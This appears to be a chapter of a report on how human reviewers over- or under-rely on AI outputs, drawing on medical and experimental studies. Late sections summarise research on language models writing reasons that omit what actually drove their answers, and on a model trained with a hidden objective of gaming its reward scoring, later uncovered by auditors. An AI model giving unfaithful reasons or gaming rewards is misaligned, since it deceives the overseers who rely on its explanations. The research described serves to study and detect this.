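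A system can also mislead people when it fails to mark something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. Incorrect prompts also changed where readers looked. This suggests that automation bias may involve more than a reluctance to disagree with the AI, since a reader who looks less carefully at an unmarked area has less evidence to judge by.

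A reviewer who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake unaided, so agreement alone does not show automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a study in which thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in all the consultations, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time if they saw it and 38.8 per cent of the time if they did not. Without this comparison, the whole 55.8 per cent might have looked like over-reliance. Even the 17-point difference could be due to chance.

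Doctors in that study listed a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. So the assistant may have misled some doctors and still improved diagnosis overall. The doctors without it had no other reference sources, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes it, so the benefit in an ordinary surgery could be smaller.

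Language models are particularly difficult to judge because they can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had inserted errors into three of the recommendations for half of the physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 73.3 per cent in this group and 84.9 per cent in the group with unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

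Using the advice was optional, and about 70 per cent of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. All participants had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The course did not fully protect them, but the trial can't show whether it helped at all, because everybody had taken it.

A similar trial in 2026 tested a more specific warning. Seventy-two physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations again contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score and traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

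In signal detection terms, the warning's figure for general accuracy can only raise or lower the physician's threshold, because it is the same for every case. The traffic light can raise sensitivity if it turns red more often for wrong recommendations. The trial tested the two together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

Some physicians resist wrong AI advice fairly well. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians on skin conditions. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the version published in 2026, the physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing reason for a wrong answer. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than physicians did. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial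 Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found much less automation bias among those with more training, but its simulation included only 20 trainee radiologists, too few for a precise estimate.

Averages also hide large differences between people of similar experience. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. The advice was wrong for two of the X-rays. About 28 per cent of the radiologists misdiagnosed both of these, and another 28 per cent diagnosed both correctly. Among the other physicians, 42 per cent misdiagnosed both and 17 per cent diagnosed both correctly. Neither years of experience nor anything else the researchers measured reliably predicted who would follow the wrong advice. People in both groups were less confident in their diagnosis when it was wrong,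 so some may have had grounds for doubt but not acted on them.

Evidence from real consultations is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment with those of physicians who had not. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot. The comparison does not show what they did when the assessment was wrong.

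### Rejecting a correct output

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this problem in their 2015 paper "Algorithm Aversion". In some of their experiments, people used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes more accurately on average. Some participants saw how well the model had done on earlier cases before deciding whether to stake their bonus on its forecasts or a person's.

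Seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. They had watched it make mistakes, and they lost confidence in it more quickly than in a person who made similar or larger ones. An officer who finds the cleaner's misread payslip might likewise start to doubt the next fifty refusals, although a system with a 2 per cent error rate is bound to make occasional mistakes.

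In these experiments, people chose between two methods for a whole series of forecasts, whereas a reviewer decides about one output at a time. A reviewer who doesn't dislike algorithms may also overturn correct outputs because they cannot tell which ones are wrong. The false alarm rate alone is not enough to determine whether dislike or this difficulty is the cause.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Fewer of them rejected the model, so their forecasts tended to be better than those of people who had to accept it unchanged or reject it. An organisation might therefore tolerate small adjustments that do slight harm, such as those in the sales forecasting study, if banning them would lead people to abandon the system.

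Other experiments have found the opposite attitude, *algorithm appreciation*: people follow advice more readily when they think it comes from an algorithm. Stated attitudes are also a poor guide to behaviour. In the chest X-ray experiment, human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. The radiologists rated the AI-labelled advice lower in quality, yet it affected their diagnoses no less than the other advice did.

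The same caution applies to *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, a survey of 61 British heart specialists by Mahdavi, White and colleagues. The specialists said they would need to be 65 to 69 per cent confident in their own diagnosis to disregard an AI that contradicted it. They would usually order another test or ask a colleague, which is sensible when there is time.

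A rule that people should decide alone above a fixed level of confidence can't suit every system, though. Suppose a doctor is 65 per cent sure of a diagnosis and an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time disagrees. If the AI's answer is independent evidence, the doctor's diagnosis has about a 17 per cent chance of being right. If the AI is right only 60 per cent of the time, the chance is still about 55 per cent. How much the doctor should defer to the AI depends on how accurate it is for cases of this kind.

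*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) describes the best strategy for someone with an alarm system. They should need less evidence to conclude that there is a problem when the alarm sounds than when it is silent, and the difference should grow as the alarm becomes more accurate. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggested that people adjust in the right direction, but not far enough. By that standard they rely too little on the alarm, even if they accept most of its outputs.

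### When the AI's opinion overlaps with the reviewer's

The economists Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Tobias Salz and the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar studied how radiologists combine an AI's opinion with their own. Radiologists examined chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and estimated the probability of each possible finding. The researchers compared these estimates with those a person would have reached by weighing both opinions correctly.

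According to a summary of a talk by Rajpurkar in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, an AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of 227 radiologists on one standard measure, but showing them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The predictions helped when the radiologists were unsure and the AI was confident, but made them less accurate when the AI was unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues identified two mistakes behind this result. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, and they treated the two as independent, although both were based on the same image.

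In a hypothetical set of 500 X-rays, 100 show pneumonia. A radiologist finds 60 of these suspicious, along with 80 of the 400 healthy ones, so a patient with a suspicious X-ray has a 43 per cent chance of pneumonia. An AI system has the same hit and false alarm rates. If its errors were independent of the radiologist's, both would suspect 36 patients with pneumonia and 16 healthy ones, and their agreement would raise the chance to 69 per cent. But if both respond to the same shadows, they might agree on 54 patients with pneumonia and 66 healthy ones, which would raise the chance to only 45 per cent. A radiologist who then treats the AI's agreement as strong confirmation is in effect counting the same evidence twice.

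Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would make them less likely to reject its correct outputs but more likely to accept its wrong ones. To reduce both mistakes, they would need to know which cases the AI judges differently from them and how often it is right about those cases.

An officer in the benefits office who confirms only that the cleaner's recorded income is over the limit relies on the same misread number as the automated decision. Opening the payslip provides an independent check of that number.

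### When a person and an AI together do better than either

"When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful" (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

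The average combines opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One possible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to follow advice about it. Another, based on the break-even calculation, is that a highly accurate AI leaves few errors for a person to correct and many correct outputs that they could wrongly change.

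The type of task mattered too. Combinations showed performance losses in decision tasks, such as classifying an image or a case, and did better in creative tasks, such as writing a text. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, so the evidence of a gain there is weaker. A benefits officer's work is a decision task, as is most of the review work that oversight laws are meant to cover.

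The review by Sánchez draws on newer medical research and also finds that the result depends on the task. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, against 5.0 with the usual reading by two radiologists. Both groups correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. In two trials of colonoscopy, AI support helped doctors find more growths that can turn into cancer. In each trial, the AI marked a particular place, which a doctor could check by looking again.

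These trials compared AI-supported doctors with ordinary practice, not with the AI alone, so they show better care but not whether doctors using AI outperform the AI by itself. Sánchez also chose the studies without a second reviewer and did not pool their results, so the review is a guide to the research but does not replace the meta-analysis.

Open-ended diagnosis has proved harder. In one trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians with access to it apparently discarded good advice or failed to ask for it effectively, although the trial did not establish why.

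In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the physician's and commented on where they disagreed. The seventy physicians averaged 75 per cent with ordinary reference sources. With the AI, they averaged 82 per cent when they answered first and 85 per cent when the AI did. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent. The redesigned system closed much of the gap, but the physicians still did not measurably improve on the AI's own score.

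Written cases probably favour the AI, because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. The physicians could not draw on information from outside the case, unlike Allegheny's call workers, who overrode scores because of things they had heard on the telephone. These experiments may therefore underestimate what reviewers contribute when they can obtain outside information.

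### Committing to a judgement first

If seeing the output distorts a reviewer's judgement, they could form their own opinion first. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an output.

In "To Trust or to Think" (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested different ways of presenting an AI's suggestions to 199 online participants. Participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrate content, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some chose an answer before they saw the suggestion and could then change it. Others had to wait for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups saw it immediately, with an explanation.

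The three forcing designs reduced the tendency to follow wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it. Participants tended to like the most effective designs least. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work, which is a problem for an employer that needs the method to work for everybody. None of the participants was an expert or faced real consequences, so the results are early support for the principle and do not prove that it works in an office or hospital.

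In the skin condition experiments, according to Columbia DBMI, both physicians and members of the public deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when a language model explained the recommendation.

Everett and colleagues, however, found no advantage in having physicians commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 3 percentage points higher overall, a difference that could be due to chance. They did significantly better, by almost 9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial could reliably detect only overall differences of about 10 points or more, so it does not rule out a modest effect in either direction. A 2026 experiment with heart sounds also found no benefit from cognitive forcing.

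These results can be partly reconciled. An AI that averages 87 per cent, against 75 for the physicians, is usually worth following, so a method that makes people rely on it less will prevent some mistakes and cause others. Having reviewers commit to an answer first is more promising where the system is often wrong in ways they can detect.

The AI system in the trial also read the physician's answer before giving its own. When the physician went first, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. The AI sometimes followed the physician even though it was instructed to disregard the earlier answer. A second opinion is less useful when the system has read the first, so an organisation that asks reviewers to commit to an answer first should withhold it from the system until the system has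 produced its own.

A system can also show evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that people using this approach kept roughly the same decision threshold as without AI, while recommendations shifted it. Two designs can differ in this way and still produce equal accuracy, so counting only correct decisions may miss a change in the kind of mistake people make.

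If an officer with nine minutes per claim had to commit to an answer before seeing the system's proposal, much of the time that automation saves would be lost. The benefits office could require this step for one claim in ten and compare the officer's first answer, the output and the final decision. If the office also established the right decision for these claims, it would learn how often officers corrected a mistake after seeing the output and how often they made one. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and their scores for the diagnosis and next steps then rose in 36 per cent of cases and fell in 8 per cent.

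## What explanations and confidence scores add

The benefits office could show officers more about each output instead of having them commit to an answer first. An *explanation* is information about how or why the system reached an output, and a *confidence score* is the system's numerical estimate of how likely its output is to be correct. Either would be meant to help an officer tell the cook's wrong refusal from the correct ones. In several experiments, however, explanations mainly made people more willing to accept whatever the system proposed.

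### What a screen can show

An officer's screen could display at least six different things, which suit different errors:

| Display | Could help an officer notice | Would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internals, meaning its formula and the weight of each feature | That the cook's brother adds 20 points whether or not he has an income | The cleaner's misread payslip, since the formula is the same for everyone |
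| The features that drove this output | That the cleaner's refusal rests on an income of 7,240 euros | The widow's exemption, since her savings really did cause the refusal |
| Similar past cases | That earlier claimants with the courier's income had a fixed monthly wage | The widow's exemption, if the office rightly refused others with such savings |
| A confidence score | Claims close to a limit, where a small mistake would change the result | The misread payslip, since 7,240 euros is far above the limit |
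| A warning that the case is unfamiliar | A pension at the age of 22 | The widow's exemption, since savings above the limit are common |
| A language model's written reasons | That the system counted the student's pension after the month it stops | Anything that influenced the answer but does not appear in the reasons |

Most of these displays use the same recorded fields as the output, so a list of features or similar cases would only make the decision to refuse the widow look more convincing. A language model that had read her bank statement might at least mention the insurer's payment.

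### Apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 online participants, on whether people who can see how a model works are better at catching its mistakes. Participants used a statistical model's prediction to help them estimate what apartments in New York had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its size and number of bedrooms. Some also saw how the model calculated the price, while others saw only the result.

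The simpler of two models used this formula, in dollars:

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000.

The formula worked fairly well for ordinary apartments, but it ignored the number of bedrooms. It valued a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $1,516,000. The researchers had made up that apartment, so it had no true price, but few buyers would pay so much for two spare bathrooms. The formula valued a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms at $1.19 million, but it had sold for $649,000. Other participants saw a model with eight features that made nearly the same predictions.

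In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned their real prices. They then estimated the prices of twelve more, with the two odd ones last. People who saw the simple formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But for ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's results. Everyone would have done better on these apartments by following the model exactly.

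On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the internals stayed closer to the inflated price. The published test results imply these differences between the groups, in standard deviations:

| Experiment | Participants | How much closer to the inflated price with visible internals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices scaled down to a typical US level | 750 | 0.34 |
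| 3. Participants priced every apartment before seeing the model | 1,000 | 0.01 (no clear difference) |
| 4. No message about the odd layout | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4. With a message about the odd layout | 403 | 0.00 |

These effects are fairly small. In the first experiment, the difference was about $37,000 on a prediction of $1.5 million. But showing people the internals was supposed to help, and where it clearly changed how far they corrected this price, they corrected it less.

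Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. They tested this in their fourth experiment by warning people, in red text, that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved estimates overall by about a third of a standard deviation, and the disadvantage of seeing the model's internals disappeared. For an even more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the disadvantage fell from 0.35 to 0.17, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

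The third experiment suggests another remedy, which is to have people estimate the price before they see a formula that could distract them from the apartment itself. However, that experiment also had a shorter training phase and reminded people of their first estimate, so comparing it with the other experiments is less direct than a randomised comparison.

The participants were not property experts, and the researchers knew which apartments were odd. An office's software would have to find the odd cases itself, and it would also attach warnings to many ordinary ones. Even so, a warning seems a better use of space on an officer's screen than a table of weights. The weights are more useful to somebody examining the whole model, as the researchers did when they used the visible weight on bathrooms to work out which apartments it would misprice.

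### Highlighted features

Many explanation tools show which features drove a single output, for instance by colouring part of an image. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether such explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. Clinicians in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

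Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a normal model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with working unaided. Predictions alone from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When explanations were added, the biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), so the explanations reduced the harm only slightly, if at all.

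University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that showed evidence of the AI's bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to recognise that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia and conclude that the prediction was worthless. Some may instead have assumed that the AI had detected something in the highlighted area that they could not see.

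Highlighting may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. The last increase could easily be due to chance.

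An explanation can also leave a reviewer's accuracy unchanged because it helps with some outputs and harms with others. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked for this in three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that simply following it would not be the best strategy. Each group had around 100 participants. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or, for the logic questions, a short argument by an expert.

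For beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89 per cent of the time. For people who also saw highlighted words as an explanation, the figure was 88 per cent. Explanations brought no significant gain in the other two tasks either.

Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, the explanations mostly raised people's threshold for doubting an output, without making them better at telling which outputs to doubt.

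The exception was the book reviews, where explanations raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes by about 5 per cent. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided. They also learned after every answer whether it was right, while an officer rarely gets feedback so promptly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI make obvious errors may have taught people to ignore it.

The researchers also tried explaining the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the uncertain answers less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. People who doubted an answer still had to find the right one to benefit.

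### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An officer can check an explanation only if checking takes less effort than deciding the claim from scratch. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that many explanations don't save this effort. Reading an AI's argument about a passage of text, for example, can take as much work as reading the passage. People who then accept the answer unchecked are saving effort, and they might start checking if it became easier or if mistakes had more serious consequences.

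Their five experiments, with 731 people, used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the drawn route did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced these mistakes, because tracing a line was much easier than solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same route but were tedious to follow, and people who had them did no better than people with no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. In a separate experiment, people accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned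 them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

A maze is an unusually favourable case because the route fully proves whether an exit is right or wrong. Some errors in the benefits office are almost as easy to check. If the screen showed the cleaner's recorded income beside an image of the line on her payslip, an officer could see the scanning error in seconds. A bar chart showing that income contributed most to her refusal would also be an explanation, but the officer would still have to open the attachment to check the income figure. No such check is possible for the widow, because whether her money is exempt depends on a letter the office has not yet received.

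### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is easy to read, so its value depends on whether it is accurate. Scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the outputs are correct. For example, 80 per cent of the outputs with a score of 80 per cent should be correct. Many models do not produce calibrated scores without adjustment. Bansal and colleagues had to use cases with known answers to adjust their review classifiers' confidence scores before showing the scores to anyone.

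Suppose the benefits system's scores were well calibrated last year, when it made 200 mistakes in 10,000 claims a month. Then the delivery firm began paying by the parcel, which added 150 wrong refusals:

| Confidence score | Claims a month | Wrong before the change | Wrong after it | Share right after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 8,000 | 40 | 190 | 97.6% |
| 97% | 1,500 | 45 | 45 | 97% |
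| 80% | 400 | 80 | 80 | 80% |
| 65% | 100 | 35 | 35 | 65% |

All the new mistakes are in the top row because the couriers' estimated incomes are well above the limit, and in the old data a refusal was almost always correct when the estimate was that high.

Before the change, an officer who read only the 2,000 claims with lower scores would have seen 160 of the 200 mistakes. After the change, the officer would still see 160, but that is fewer than half of the 350. The 150 additional mistakes are all in claims with higher scores, so the score has become less reliable for the claims the officer skips.

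The average understates the problem for couriers. If the top row includes 200 refused claims from couriers, and about 150 of those refusals are wrong, the system is giving a score of 99.5 per cent to outputs that are right only a quarter of the time. The office could recalibrate the system by checking recent decisions and lowering the top score to 97.6 per cent. That score would be correct on average, but still far too high for couriers and slightly too low for everybody else. To fix this, the office would have to correct the income estimate itself, or at least calculate the score separately for people with irregular pay.

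Calibration alone does not make a confidence score useful. A system that gave every claim a confidence score of 98 per cent would have been perfectly calibrated last year, but it would not have helped officers decide which claims to doubt.

### When a different model would have given a different score

Scores can also differ between models that are equally accurate overall. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* at a selective American university, which showed its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. The score estimated the likelihood of admission based on past decisions. The researchers built two models in the same way from slightly different historical data. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to more than 70 per cent of applicants.

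For each of 19,545 applications, officers saw a score from one of two models, chosen at random, so the same application could appear with a 7 or a 9. Applicants shown with the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted, even when the two models disagreed widely.

The officers did not see both scores or any measure of uncertainty, so the experiment does not test whether displaying uncertainty helps. It does show that experts can see a score without being swayed by arbitrary differences in it. However, the officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, with no cut-off. A benefits officer who sees a proposed refusal and has nine minutes to review it is under more pressure to accept it.

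It is harder to say whether the officers were right to give the score so little weight, because admission decisions have no correct answer to check them against. People who are not influenced by a score also miss out on any useful information it contains.

### Written reasons from a language model

Language models can explain an output in ordinary sentences, which seems more useful than a coloured map or a number. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a scan and a short description. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

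Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasons scored highest, 12.2 percentage points above those without AI and 7.2 points above those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists judge whether the AI was right.

The figures for wrong diagnoses support that conclusion less strongly. When both the AI's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasons and 30.6 per cent with the brief output. Those who saw step-by-step reasons tended to accept correct diagnoses more often, so they seem to have raised fewer false alarms without catching more errors.

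Some of the gain from step-by-step reasons also came from the AI being more accurate. It was right in 80 per cent of cases when it gave those reasons and 75 per cent when it gave the brief output. In cases where the AI was equally accurate in every format, the step-by-step reasons had no significant advantage. The list of five diagnoses was the least effective format at preventing mistakes. When its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis at least 63 per cent of the time.

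Sources are another form of explanation, and readers can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with extracts from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

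The physicians also rated whether each extract supported the model's answer. The model was right 92.9 per cent of the time when at least one extract seemed to support its answer and 65.8 per cent when none did. But 11 of its 24 wrong answers also had an extract that most raters considered supportive. When physicians had first answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer from the model, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no extract seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

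Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers would seem well supported. Questions with convincing but misleading extracts may have been harder, and physicians who were already unsure may have read the extracts more generously. The difference is still large enough to suggest that a relevant-looking source can persuade an expert to abandon a correct answer.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the value of written explanations depends on the task. With visual puzzles, 27 people were right 37.0 per cent of the time when working alone and 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer. Then seeing an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate, at 48.8 per cent.

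Reasons written by ChatGPT-5 helped people answer law school logic questions. Participants who saw them correctly answered 47.5 per cent of the questions that the AI got wrong, compared with 27.5 per cent for those who saw only its answer. They also agreed more often with its correct answers. Displayed probabilities helped far less. Each group had only 20 people, and the AI was wrong on four questions in ten, far more often than most systems that offices would use.

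Explanations may have been easier to check for the logic questions, because each question contained everything needed to test an argument. A radiologist has to read the scan again to test a claim about a shadow on it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from medical studies that nearly every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

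### Reasons that leave out the cause

Written reasons are *faithful* if they describe what led the model to its answer. They can be unfaithful even when every sentence in them is true.

A language model produces text piece by piece, calculating each piece from the whole input and all the text so far, but the reader sees only the words. Reasons given after the answer cannot have influenced it, while reasons given first can, but so can anything else in the input. Developers usually train models to give good answers and readable explanations, and it is much harder to reward explanations for matching the calculation.

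Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023) that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. In one test, they gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A for the next question, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

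In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Later models may do better or worse, but the test shows that long, detailed reasoning can omit a factor that changed the answer.

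Suppose the benefits office used a language model to read the comments on each form, and claims with spelling mistakes were refused more often. The written reasons might mention only high rent and unanswered letters. Both would be true, so an officer reading one file could not detect the problem. To test for it, the office could correct only the spelling and run the claims again. If some decisions changed, the stated reasons were incomplete.

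Whether this matters depends on how the officer uses the reasons. If the officer wants to know whether the facts and rules justify a refusal, they can check the argument on its merits, whatever produced it. But the reasons must be faithful if the officer is using them to find out whether the model treats some people unfairly, and the officer cannot tell from the text whether they are.

### Looking inside the model

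Interpretability tools are meant to avoid this problem by examining the model's calculation directly instead of relying on the model's own explanation. The simplest ones produce maps of the image areas that influenced the output, like those shown to the neurosurgeons. Cohen and colleagues tested another kind of map, made by covering parts of a picture in turn and measuring how much the output changes. Among 100 people working on visual puzzles, those who saw such a map were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer.

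The tools are more useful to specialists looking for a fault in the model as a whole. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the scoring system used to train it. One supposed flaw was that the system gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to its internal workings and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

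The successful teams combined interpretability tools with searches of the training data and specially designed questions, so their success does not show how much the interpretability tools contributed. The teams were also experts who had time to investigate a single model and knew that something was wrong with it. A benefits officer, by contrast, has only minutes for each file, and most files contain no error.

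## Why attention and skill decline when errors are rare

In the benefits office, 49 of every 50 files an officer opens contain no error. People checking for errors become less likely to spot them as the hours pass. They also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they are rested, and they get out of practice at work that a system does for them. These problems have different causes, so a rest break that solves one may not help with the others.

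### Long watches

During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines seemed to miss more signals towards the end of a watch. To study the problem, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had observers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step per second, and press a key when it occasionally jumped two steps. In two-hour sessions, observers missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25 per cent in each later half-hour, although the jumps were easy to see for anyone paying attention. Psychologists call the ability to keep up attention *vigilance*, and its decline over a session the *vigilance decrement*.

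Researchers still disagree about why people get worse at spotting rare errors. Some think people's minds drift because the task is dull. Others think that waiting for a rare signal is hard work that uses up a limited capacity, which would explain why people often describe such tasks as demanding and stressful. People may also start to need more evidence before they respond, in which case false alarms should fall along with correct detections. John McCarley and Yusuke Yamani separated these possibilities in a 2021 experiment and found signs of all three: people needed more evidence to respond, were less able to distinguish signals from non-signals, and had more moments of complete inattention.

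Mackworth's task most resembles the job of an officer who monitors totals and warnings on a screen. An officer who opens one file after another sets their own pace and has something to read, so their attention may decline less or more slowly.

### Rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in "Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches" (2005) that rarity itself causes people to miss things. Participants looked for tools among other objects in images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. This rise in misses as targets become rarer is called the *prevalence effect*, and it appears even in fairly short sessions.

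*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews explanations for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. In the leading account, people who rarely find a target need more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up searching sooner. An earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz confirmed that the effect comes mainly from a change in the threshold for responding, while sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, changes little.

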